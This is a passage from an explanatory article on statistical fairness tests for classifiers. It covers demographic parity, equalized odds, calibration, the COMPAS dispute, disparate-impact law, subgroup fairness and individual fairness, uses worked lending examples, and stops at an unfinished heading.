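# Fairness tests for classifiers and their use as evidence in disputes over algorithmic accountability

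## What a classifier decides, and what its operator must answer for

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a category. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applications to approve, employers to decide which candidates to interview, and public bodies to pick out benefit claims for investigation. Programmers can write such a rule by hand, but software now derives many of them from records of past cases. A fairness test checks the resulting decisions for wrongful differences between groups, such as men and women, or between similar individuals.

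Statistical definitions of fairness are older than machine learning. Specialists in educational and employment testing argued over how to define a fair test through the 1960s and 1970s, spurred by the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the argument had mostly died down by 1980. It revived after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's maker replied that ProPublica had its statistics wrong and that the program was fair.

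### From inputs to a decision

Suppose a lender wants to know who will repay. It gathers the files of past borrowers, each with some inputs (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and a label recording whether that person repaid. A learning algorithm then searches for weights on the inputs that reproduce the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, an old method and still a common one in credit, the model adds up the weighted inputs and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

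s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

The score s(x) estimates the chance that an applicant with inputs x will repay. The lender picks a threshold t and approves everyone whose score is at least t.

Someone has to choose the threshold, because the data do not supply it. A lender that earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 1,000 on a default breaks even at a score of 0.5. If a default costs it 3,000, the break-even point rises to 0.75, and the lender now refuses many people it would have approved, even though the model and its scores have not changed. Someone also has to decide what counts as repayment, over how many months, and which inputs the model may use. Complaints about "the algorithm" are often about one of these choices.

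### One lender, two groups

Now suppose 1,500 people apply, 1,000 from group A and 500 from group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. In group A, 600 people would repay, and in group B, 200 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome being predicted, so the base rates here are 60% and 40%. The lender's classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. It approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

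A confusion matrix sorts such decisions by what the classifier predicted and what was true. These are the matrices for the two groups, side by side:

| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 480 | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| Would not repay | 80 | 320 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 220 | 280 |

Approval is the "positive" decision here. In group A, the 480 applicants who would repay and are approved are true positives, and the 120 who would repay but are refused are false negatives. The 80 who are approved but would default are false positives, and the 320 who are refused and would default are true negatives.

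A group's selection rate is the share of it that receives the favourable decision: 560 of 1,000, or 56%, for group A, and 220 of 500, or 44%, for group B. The gap comes entirely from the base rates, since

selection rate = 0.8 × base rate + 0.2 × (1 − base rate),

which gives 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 for group A and 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 for group B.

A real lender would never see the whole table. It learns whether approved borrowers repay, but the people it refuses have no loan to repay, so it has to guess the "refused" columns unless those people borrowed elsewhere or it approved some weak applicants as an experiment. The base rates are also somewhat suspect, because group B's 40% repayment rate could partly reflect worse loan terms that lenders gave the group in the past, which the matrix doesn't show.

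### Why deleting the attribute does not delete its influence

A lending model can discriminate by race even if race is not one of its inputs, because postcode alone can act as a proxy for it. Computer scientists call the policy of leaving race out "fairness through unawareness", and a lender accused of bias can easily cite it as a defence.

The same 1,500 people now live in two postcodes. North has 900 members of group A and 100 of group B, while South has 100 of group A and 400 of group B. In this example, members of each group repay at the same rate wherever they live, so address is related to repayment only through its link to the group. The lender deletes the group column and trains a new model on postcode alone. In North 580 of the 1,000 residents would repay, and in South 220 of the 500, so the model's scores are 0.58 and 0.44. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves everybody in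 North and nobody in South.

The lender therefore gives loans to 90% of group A and 20% of group B. It turns away 160 of the 200 people in group B who would have repaid. It also turns away 60 people in group A who would have repaid, because of who their neighbours are.

The postcode here is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Anyone who guessed "A" for every North address and "B" for every South one would be right about 1,300 of the 1,500 applicants. Real models may have hundreds of inputs. Each may be only a weak clue to a person's race or sex, but together they are a stronger one. The essay *How big data is unfair* describes race and gender as "redundantly encoded" in any sufficiently rich set of inputs, so removing one proxy leaves others in place.

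Removing every feature that correlates with race isn't much of a remedy either, because the model might have very little left to base its predictions on. Income, for example, differs between racial groups in the United States, but it also bears directly on whether someone can repay a loan. *How big data is unfair* offers no rule for separating the acceptable correlations from the worrying ones, and holds that no principled rule exists.

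Proxies can also be deliberate. *Mirror Mirror*, a survey of fairness definitions, gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders once refused mortgages in whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. A ban on using group membership does not guarantee equal results, and it does not stop a lender from deliberately discriminating by neighbourhood.

### Treatment, impact and the three steps

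US law calls these two situations disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lender that uses postcodes to exclude group B is doing this, even if its data doesn't record who belongs to the group. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group without sufficient justification. Where the law recognises such claims, a lender can be liable even if it had no bad motive.

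The second idea entered employment law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately screened out Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

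Congress wrote the framework into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, describes its three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
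3. If the employer manages that, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would do the job with less impact. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

In the lender's case, the first step requires showing the gap between approval rates of 56% and 44%, and proving that the classifier, not another part of the process, produces it. For the second, the lender could point out that 640 of its 780 approved borrowers, or 82%, repay, compared with 53% of all applicants, so the model does select for repayment. For the third, a challenger might build a model that also uses rent payment records, and show that it approves 240 people from group B instead of 220, with the same approvals in group A and no more defaults.

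The standard for each step is disputed. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies (EEOC, 1978), generally require an employer to validate a test that has an adverse impact, for example with data showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel argues for a much lower bar at step two, requiring only a rational link to a valid business purpose. At step three it argues for a higher bar, under which the alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, whereas the Guidelines require only that it be "substantially equally valid". This difference can decide a case about a classifier, because an alternative model that shrinks the gap but loses half a percentage point of accuracy might pass under the Guidelines' wording and fail under the stricter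 one.

Legal views differ on why a disparity matters. On the *Griggs* reading, an unjustified barrier is itself the wrong, even if no one intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel treats a disparity as possible evidence of intentional discrimination and gives it little weight where intent is unlikely.

The two prohibitions can also conflict. The lender could close its gap by lowering the threshold for group B alone until 280 of its members, or 56%, got loans. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, a 2018 machine-learning paper, describes this as achieving equal impact through purposeful treatment disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had engaged in disparate treatment by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. The Court's reason was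 that the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. A poor result on a fairness test therefore does not by itself permit an employer to adjust outcomes by race.

Federal agencies are reducing enforcement against disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rule, effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, but Title VII's three steps remain law, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

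### The four-fifths rule

The most common measure of the first step is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For the lender, it is 0.44 / 0.56, or 0.79.

That is just below the four-fifths threshold. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above that threshold as no such evidence. The rule concerns hiring and promotion, but people who analyse lending also use it. In 2023 the EEOC issued guidance, *Title VII and AI*, on assessing adverse impact in software that uses artificial intelligence.

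The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, not the legal standard. It appears nowhere in Title VII's description of a disparate impact case, and the Guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap in selection rates can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.

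The lender's figures show why those exceptions are needed. Four more approvals in group B, 224 instead of 220, would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80, which satisfies the rule, though hardly anything would have changed for group B. Sample size matters even more. With 1,500 applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if both groups had the same chance of approval. With a tenth as many applicants, and approvals of 56 out of 100 and 22 out of 50, the ratio would still be 0.79, but it would be much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

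Someone must also keep data on who belongs to which group, because nobody can compute an impact ratio without it. A lender that deletes the protected attribute from its records, and not just from its model, cannot run the test. The Guidelines call for employers to keep records of selection by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has kept none and also employs unusually few members of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

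### Accountability

Accountability is the duty to justify one's decisions to the people they affect, or to an overseer who can impose consequences, such as a court that can award damages or a regulator that can issue fines. Publishing a number on a website is not accountability if nobody can question the number or act on the answer.

Either side in such an exchange can offer a fairness test as evidence. Suppose a refused applicant from group B challenges the lender over the ratio of 0.79. The lender replies that it approves exactly 80% of reliable applicants and 20% of unreliable ones in both groups. Both claims are true of the same 1,500 decisions. While the base rates differ, no classifier that beats chance can equalise the approval rates and both of those error rates at once. Neither figure shows why the lender chose its inputs or whether it looked for a better model. What does a test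 result prove when one party owes a justification and the other has to decide whether to accept it?

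## Comparing selection and error rates between groups

The refused applicant and the lender both appeal to group fairness, which covers any condition that compares a statistic, such as a selection rate or an error rate, between groups. They disagree about which statistic to compare. Let Y = 1 if a person would repay and 0 if not, let Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves that person, and let G be the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G) is the share of a group that gets a loan. Any further condition after the bar restricts the calculation to members of the group who meet it.

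| Condition | What must be equal in every group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G), the selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G), the true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate, and also P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G), the false positive rate | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G), the precision | 85.7% | 72.7% |

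The lender satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity. It fails predictive parity and demographic parity, and its selection rates differ enough between groups to fail the four-fifths rule.

### Whose complaint each condition captures

Demographic parity concerns how loans are distributed between groups. An applicant from group B can invoke it without knowing who would have repaid, which is useful if she distrusts the lender's repayment records. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to it. The first is that a lender could meet the condition by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, so long as the approval percentages match. The second is that, when base rates differ, the condition rules out even a classifier that approves exactly the people who would repay. The textbook chapter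 *Classification* adds that the people chosen carelessly do worse, which gives their group a bad track record.

Equal opportunity addresses the complaint of someone who would have repaid a loan but was turned down. Equalized odds also compares people who would not repay. If false positive rates differ between groups, the complaint is that the lender is more lenient toward one group, approving its bad risks more often than the other's. In criminal justice, the "positive" prediction is usually the unfavorable one, "high risk", so a false positive is a person whom the tool has wrongly marked as dangerous.

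Both conditions accept Y as given, so any effect of past loan terms on group B's repayment record carries over into the comparison. Another objection is that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier generally has unequal error rates, so equalising those rates means predicting less accurately for some people. *Classification* responds that comparing error rates at least shows who is harmed by the mistakes.

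Predictive parity naturally concerns whoever has to act on the prediction, since it compares how often approved borrowers in each group repay. Among the lender's approved borrowers, 27% in group B default, compared with 14% in group A, so this comparison points in the opposite direction from the approval rates. A refused applicant from group A could cite the same 1,500 decisions as proof that the lender holds group B to a lower standard.

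That would be too quick, and calibration helps to explain why. Calibration applies to the score S, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) = s for every score s and every group,

so that among people who score 0.7, seven in ten repay, whichever group they belong to. The postcode model from the previous section fails this. It gives everyone in North a score of 0.58, but 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay there. The score is right for the postcode as a whole and wrong for both groups.

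Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. Suppose approved borrowers all score either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If a larger share of group A's approved borrowers score 0.9, a larger share of them will repay than in group B, even though the lender applied the same threshold to everyone.

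Calibration also takes little extra work. Ordinary training is meant to produce the best available estimate of P(Y = 1), and that estimate is calibrated in every group. In *Classification*, a standard model trained on census data to predict income was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, without any fairness adjustment. This works only if group membership can be inferred from the model's inputs, which was only roughly possible for the postcode model. A company that offers calibration as evidence of fairness has therefore mostly shown that it trained its model competently.

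### Why the conditions conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier finds N × p × (1 − FNR) true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate, and makes N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives, where FPR is the false positive rate. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, as the precision. Among the people with a positive prediction, the ratio of wrong to right predictions is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ways of counting that ratio equal gives

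(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 1.5 × 80/480 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the lender's group A and 0.667 × 60/160 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group B. The error rates match only because the difference in precision cancels the difference in base rates. If precision were 80% in both groups and the true positive rate stayed at 80%, the false positive rate would be 30% in group A and 13% in group B.

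If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. *Classification* notes an exception for a classifier that makes no false positives. For example, a lender that lends only against a full cash deposit might have a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so the false negative rates could match too.

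Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't.

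The core of the argument is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not, each the same in both groups. Then in a group with base rate p,

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

For group A, x = 1.5 × (1 − y), and for group B, x = 0.667 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions, including the trivial one of giving everyone the base rate as their score.

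Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The same limit applies if a judge replaces the software, because the proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known clash between these conditions began before most of the proofs existed. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its maker, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 "low". For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted every score above 4 as "higher risk".

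| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its headline finding on the false positive rates, which were higher for Black defendants. White defendants had the higher false negative rate, meaning that among people who were arrested again, they were far more likely to have a low rating. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

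Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion, citing "accuracy equity and predictive parity". A higher-risk rating was right about 60% of the time for both races. The company called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different score distributions. It also said the error figures were of no practical use to people working in the courts. This objection has some merit, since a judge sees the rating and cannot yet know who will be arrested again.

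ProPublica replied by considering the defendants' perspective. COMPAS had put more Black defendants in the higher-risk category (59%) than were arrested again (51%), but fewer white defendants (35%) than were arrested again (39%). The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Both sets of figures are correct because they express the same mistakes as percentages of different totals. The 805 Black defendants wrongly rated higher-risk are 45% of the 1,795 who were not arrested again and 37% of the 2,174 who were rated higher-risk. The 349 white defendants wrongly rated higher-risk are 23% of the white defendants who were not arrested again and 41% of those rated higher-risk. The tool treated Black defendants worse by ProPublica's measure, which uses the first total, but slightly better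 by Northpointe's, which uses the second.

The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and Chouldechova's identity splits that ratio into three factors. A factor of 1.63 comes from the difference in rearrest rates, 0.85 comes from the slightly higher precision for Black defendants, and 1.38 comes from the tool flagging 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. A tool with the same precision and the same false negative rate for both races would still have had a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants.

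Critics also attacked ProPublica's methods. Some thought its cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at 7 too. ProPublica also ran a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, age, sex and later arrests. This evidence is weaker because the model sorted people into only three age bands, and age was the strongest predictor of the score. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in the two-year data, which many other researchers had by then reused. ProPublica had dropped people with too short a follow-up only if they had not been rearrested, which inflated the rearrest rates and the precision for both races. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because these are calculated separately for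 people who were not rearrested and people who were.

None of the statistics in the dispute can correct for differences in policing. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the measured difference in base rates comes from police behaviour, and this affects every figure in the table except the count of ratings.

Each side, then, chose the test that supported it. With unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, COMPAS was bound to fail at least one of the two tests, so a judge can learn very little merely from its passing or failing one. A party that relies on either result should also explain why that test suits the decision, and the explanation is more convincing if the party gave it before seeing the numbers. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) includes a decision diagram for choosing a test, based on questions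 such as whether reliable outcomes exist, whether base rates differ and how much harm mistakes cause.

How much harm a gap in COMPAS's false positive rates does depends on how courts use a high score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties are 12 months apart, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a high score led only to extra help, the same gap in false positive rates would be much harder to call a harm.

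Four groups of researchers independently concluded that no score could satisfy both sides, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Chouldechova also reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about both races. The share of higher-risk ratings that proved right stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose to 69% for Black defendants, so the same rating now meant a different level of risk depending on race. Broward County told ProPublica that it had changed nothing. Stanford researchers noted in The Washington Post (2016) that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy when it upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

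### How certain a measured gap is

All of these rates come from samples, and a different sample would give different rates. For two groups with measured rates r_A and r_B, based on n_A and n_B people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(r_A − r_B) ± 1.96 × √( r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ).

Each n counts only the people to whom the rate applies, so it can be much smaller than the full sample. The lender has 1,500 applicants, but its true positive rates are calculated from only the 600 people in group A and 200 in group B who would repay. Its measured gap of zero therefore has a margin of 6.4 percentage points either way. With a tenth of the applicants, the margin would be about 20 points, and the lender could report no gap while the true rates were 15 points apart. A small sample therefore weakens the evidence from a pass as well as from a failure. Someone who wants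 to demonstrate equality should set the largest tolerable gap in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it.

In ProPublica's counts, the gap in false positive rates is 21 percentage points, with an interval from 18 to 25, which is too large to attribute to chance. The gap in precision is 3.8 points, with an interval from about zero to nearly 8. Northpointe's "parity" is therefore compatible with no difference in precision, but also with higher-risk ratings that were noticeably more reliable for Black defendants.

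In a hypothesis test, the analyst assumes that the classifier is fair, works out how unlikely the observed data would then be, and rejects that assumption if they would be unlikely enough. In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as large as the real one. A newer family of tests measures how much the data would have to change for the model to count as fair. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) extends this idea from classifiers to models that predict a quantity, such as an exam grade.

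Their procedure considers every way of altering people's inputs and outcomes, with group membership held fixed, that would make the model fair. It then takes the cheapest one, where the cost grows with the distance moved. The squared distance is the test statistic T. It is zero if the data already meet the condition, but sampling noise usually pushes it above zero even for a fair model, so Li and colleagues derive how large it could get by chance and reject fairness only beyond that point. For a linear model and a requirement of equal average predictions, their formula reduces to

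T = q_A × q_B × (gap in average prediction)² / ‖w‖²,

where q_A and q_B are the groups' shares of the sample and ‖w‖ is the length of the model's vector of weights. On artificial data the test raised fewer false alarms than permutation tests did. On real student records it found significant gender disparities across several models that predict grades. The versions for classifiers are still slow to compute, by Li and colleagues' account, and mostly handle only yes-or-no decisions.

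The statistical significance of a gap is separate from its size. With a million applicants split evenly between two groups, a gap of half a percentage point in approval rates is highly significant statistically, but few courts would care about it.

### When a classifier fails only for a combination

An auditor who compares one attribute at a time can miss a large disparity. Suppose another lender has 400 applicants and approves half of them:

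| Approved | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Groups A and B both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do men and women. But women in group A and men in group B get loans at two-thirds the rate of everyone else, well below the four-fifths threshold. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

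Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so 1,500 applicants would average fewer than two per combination. Even where the numbers are adequate, an auditor who tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms from a fair classifier. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply a subgroup's gap by its share of the population and set a limit on the result. In the table, the women of group A are a quarter of the applicants and fall 10 points below the overall rate, which gives 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The method uses a learning algorithm to search for the subgroup with the worst violation, which avoids listing them all. The weighting limits noise from tiny subgroups, but it can also hide large gaps, since a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants could fall 50 points below the overall rate and score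 only 0.005.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the same year, applies the same idea to scores. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup of a large collection chosen in advance, including subgroups that overlap. If the collection includes women, people under 30 and women under 30, then in each of these groups about seven in ten people who score 0.7 must have the outcome. The method looks for a subgroup and a score level where the predictions are too high or too low on average, shifts those predictions to correct the error, and repeats. Every sufficiently large correction makes the score more accurate overall, so the process must eventually stop.

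The requirements of multicalibration don't conflict with one another, since the best possible score is calibrated in any subgroup that its inputs can define. But like other calibrated scores, a multicalibrated score will have the kind of unequal error rates that ProPublica complained about if base rates differ between groups.

### Setting thresholds by group

The most direct way to enforce any of the conditions on selection and error rates is to change the cut-offs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues call this post-processing. It needs only each person's score and group, plus enough past outcomes to calculate the error rates at each cut-off.

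To get equal opportunity, the lender picks a target true positive rate, say 80%, and finds the threshold in each group that achieves it. Equalized odds is harder because one threshold per group has to equalize both the true and false positive rates across groups. Raising a threshold lowers both rates, and the curve of possible pairs, called the ROC curve, usually differs between groups. Where the curves don't meet at a useful point, the lender has to randomize some decisions.

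Suppose the lender's classifier worked less well for group B, with a true positive rate of 70% instead of group A's 80% and the same false positive rate of 20%. Using only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the lender cannot raise group B's true positive rate to 80% without approving more bad risks. One way to equalise the rates is to randomly refuse about 75 of the 560 group A applicants it had approved and approve about 15 of the 440 it had refused. This gives both groups rates of 70% and 20% without making anyone in group B better off.

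Hardt and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that it gives the lender a reason to collect better data about group B, because the lender loses money for as long as it predicts badly for that group. In their study of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, equalized odds cost the lender considerably more than equal opportunity did.

Hardt and colleagues also show that these statistics cannot establish what a correction would remedy. They construct two scenarios in which outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the score combines a person's financial record with the person's group, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Any test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores must give the same result in both scenarios. Adjusting the scores to satisfy equalized odds would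 undo the profiling in the first and compensate one group for its lower wealth in the second. They conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate, and that neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive.

Group-specific thresholds use the protected attribute openly, which raises the same disparate treatment problem that New Haven faced with its firefighters. A lender might need a threshold of 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B. Two applicants who both score 0.50 would then get opposite decisions, and the lender could explain the refusal only by the applicant's group.

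## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

When a lender sets different score thresholds for different groups, an applicant can be refused a loan that someone in another group got with the same score. Comparing group rates does not capture this complaint, because it is about two individuals. Individual fairness addresses this complaint by requiring that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned this old principle into a mathematical condition, and most later work on the subject starts from that condition.

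### The Lipschitz condition

A similarity metric d(x, y) says how far apart two people are for the purpose of a given decision. Here it runs from 0, for people who are alike in every way that matters, to 1. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, so a decision can involve chance. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance D between two people's outcomes is simply the difference between their approval probabilities. The classifier is individually fair if

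D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Under individual fairness, the difference between two people's approval probabilities can be no greater than the distance between them, d(x, y). Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart, and a lender approves them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The difference of 0.3 is three times the limit. The lender could comply by raising the lower probability to 0.8 or cutting the higher one to 0.7. Some later papers multiply d(x, y) by a constant, including *FairExpand* (2025), which deals with networks where similarity is known for only some pairs. If the constant is 3, the original pair passes.

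An ordinary threshold fails the test. Suppose the metric is the difference in credit scores and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. Applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 are 0.002 apart, but their approval probabilities are 0 and 1. Any other threshold has the same problem unless it falls in a wide gap where nobody scores. To comply, the lender has to raise the probability of approval gradually with the score. If it always refuses people who score 0, it can't give someone who scores 0.7 more than a 70% chance of approval.

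This would make lending depend heavily on chance. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a similar formal principle would forbid a minimum driving age. People's intuitions about lotteries are also inconsistent. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, recounts Cynthia Dwork's puzzle about ten felons and five prison beds. Choosing five at random to go to prison seems unacceptable, yet people accept a judge who hears the cases in random order, jails the first five and releases the rest because the prison is full.

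Many classifiers meet the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. The lender can choose the most profitable. If g(x) is its expected gain from approving person x, and p(x) is that person's approval probability, it solves

maximise the sum of p(x) × g(x), subject to |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair and 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, although 1,500 applicants produce more than 1.1 million pairs. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart, and the lender expects to gain 300 on one and lose 200 on the other. The best fair policy approves the good risk for certain and the bad risk with probability 0.9, for expected earnings of 300 − 180 = 120, compared with 300 without the fairness constraint. If the expected loss were 400, the best policy would always refuse the bad risk and, because the two applicants are similar, would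 also refuse the good one 90% of the time.

### When parity is unfair, and when fairness brings parity

Dwork and colleagues wanted a condition on individuals because demographic parity permits treatment that they call blatantly unfair. For example, a firm can deliberately invite weak minority candidates to interview, then cite their poor performance as a reason to hire none. An advertiser can show an advert to equal shares of two groups, but target interested people in one and uninterested people in the other. Parity can also lead to poor choices without malice. Suppose the most talented students in one group go into engineering, while those in the rest of the population go into finance. An employer that recruits economists from both at equal rates will miss the best people in the first group.

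Individual fairness sometimes produces parity by itself, depending on the earthmover distance between the groups. If each group were a pile of sand, spread out according to where its members stand in the metric, the earthmover distance would be the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair classifier can have.

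The first half of the proof pairs members of the two groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Within each pair, the approval probabilities differ by at most the distance between the two people. The groups' approval rates therefore differ by at most the average of these distances, which is the earthmover distance. The second half uses linear programming theory to show that some fair classifier reaches this limit.

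An outsider can use the theorem to infer unfair treatment of individuals from group figures. Suppose a metric treats borrowers as identical if they are equally reliable, and puts reliable and unreliable borrowers 0.5 apart. The lender's groups are 60% and 40% reliable, so matching their distributions means moving a fifth of group B a distance of 0.5, which gives an earthmover distance of 0.10. Approval rates can therefore differ by at most 10 points if the lender treats similar people similarly. The lender's rates differ by 12, so it must have treated some pair too differently. It approves 80% of reliable applicants and 20% of unreliable ones, a difference of 60 points where the metric allows 50. If the metric put reliable and unreliable borrowers 1 apart, the limit on the group difference would be 20 points and the lender would pass.

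When the groups are far apart, parity and the Lipschitz condition conflict. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Nine in ten of its members are in a low-credit cluster, along with a tenth of the majority. If a lender must treat everyone in the cluster alike and also satisfy parity, it can do little except give everybody nearly the same odds. Without parity, however, a hostile lender could show the whole cluster an insulting advert, driving away most of the minority but only a tenth of the majority.

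"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes a form of "fair affirmative action" that keeps parity and the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition between groups. It matches minority members to majority members so that the total distance is as small as possible, then gives each minority member the odds of the people matched to them. On a single scale such as a credit score, the strongest minority applicants get roughly the same odds as the strongest majority applicants, which prevents a lender from filling a quota with people it expects to fail. Another option is to adjust the metric, as some colleges do when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Both versions use group membership openly, so in the United States they face the same disparate treatment problem as group-specific thresholds.

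### Where the metric comes from

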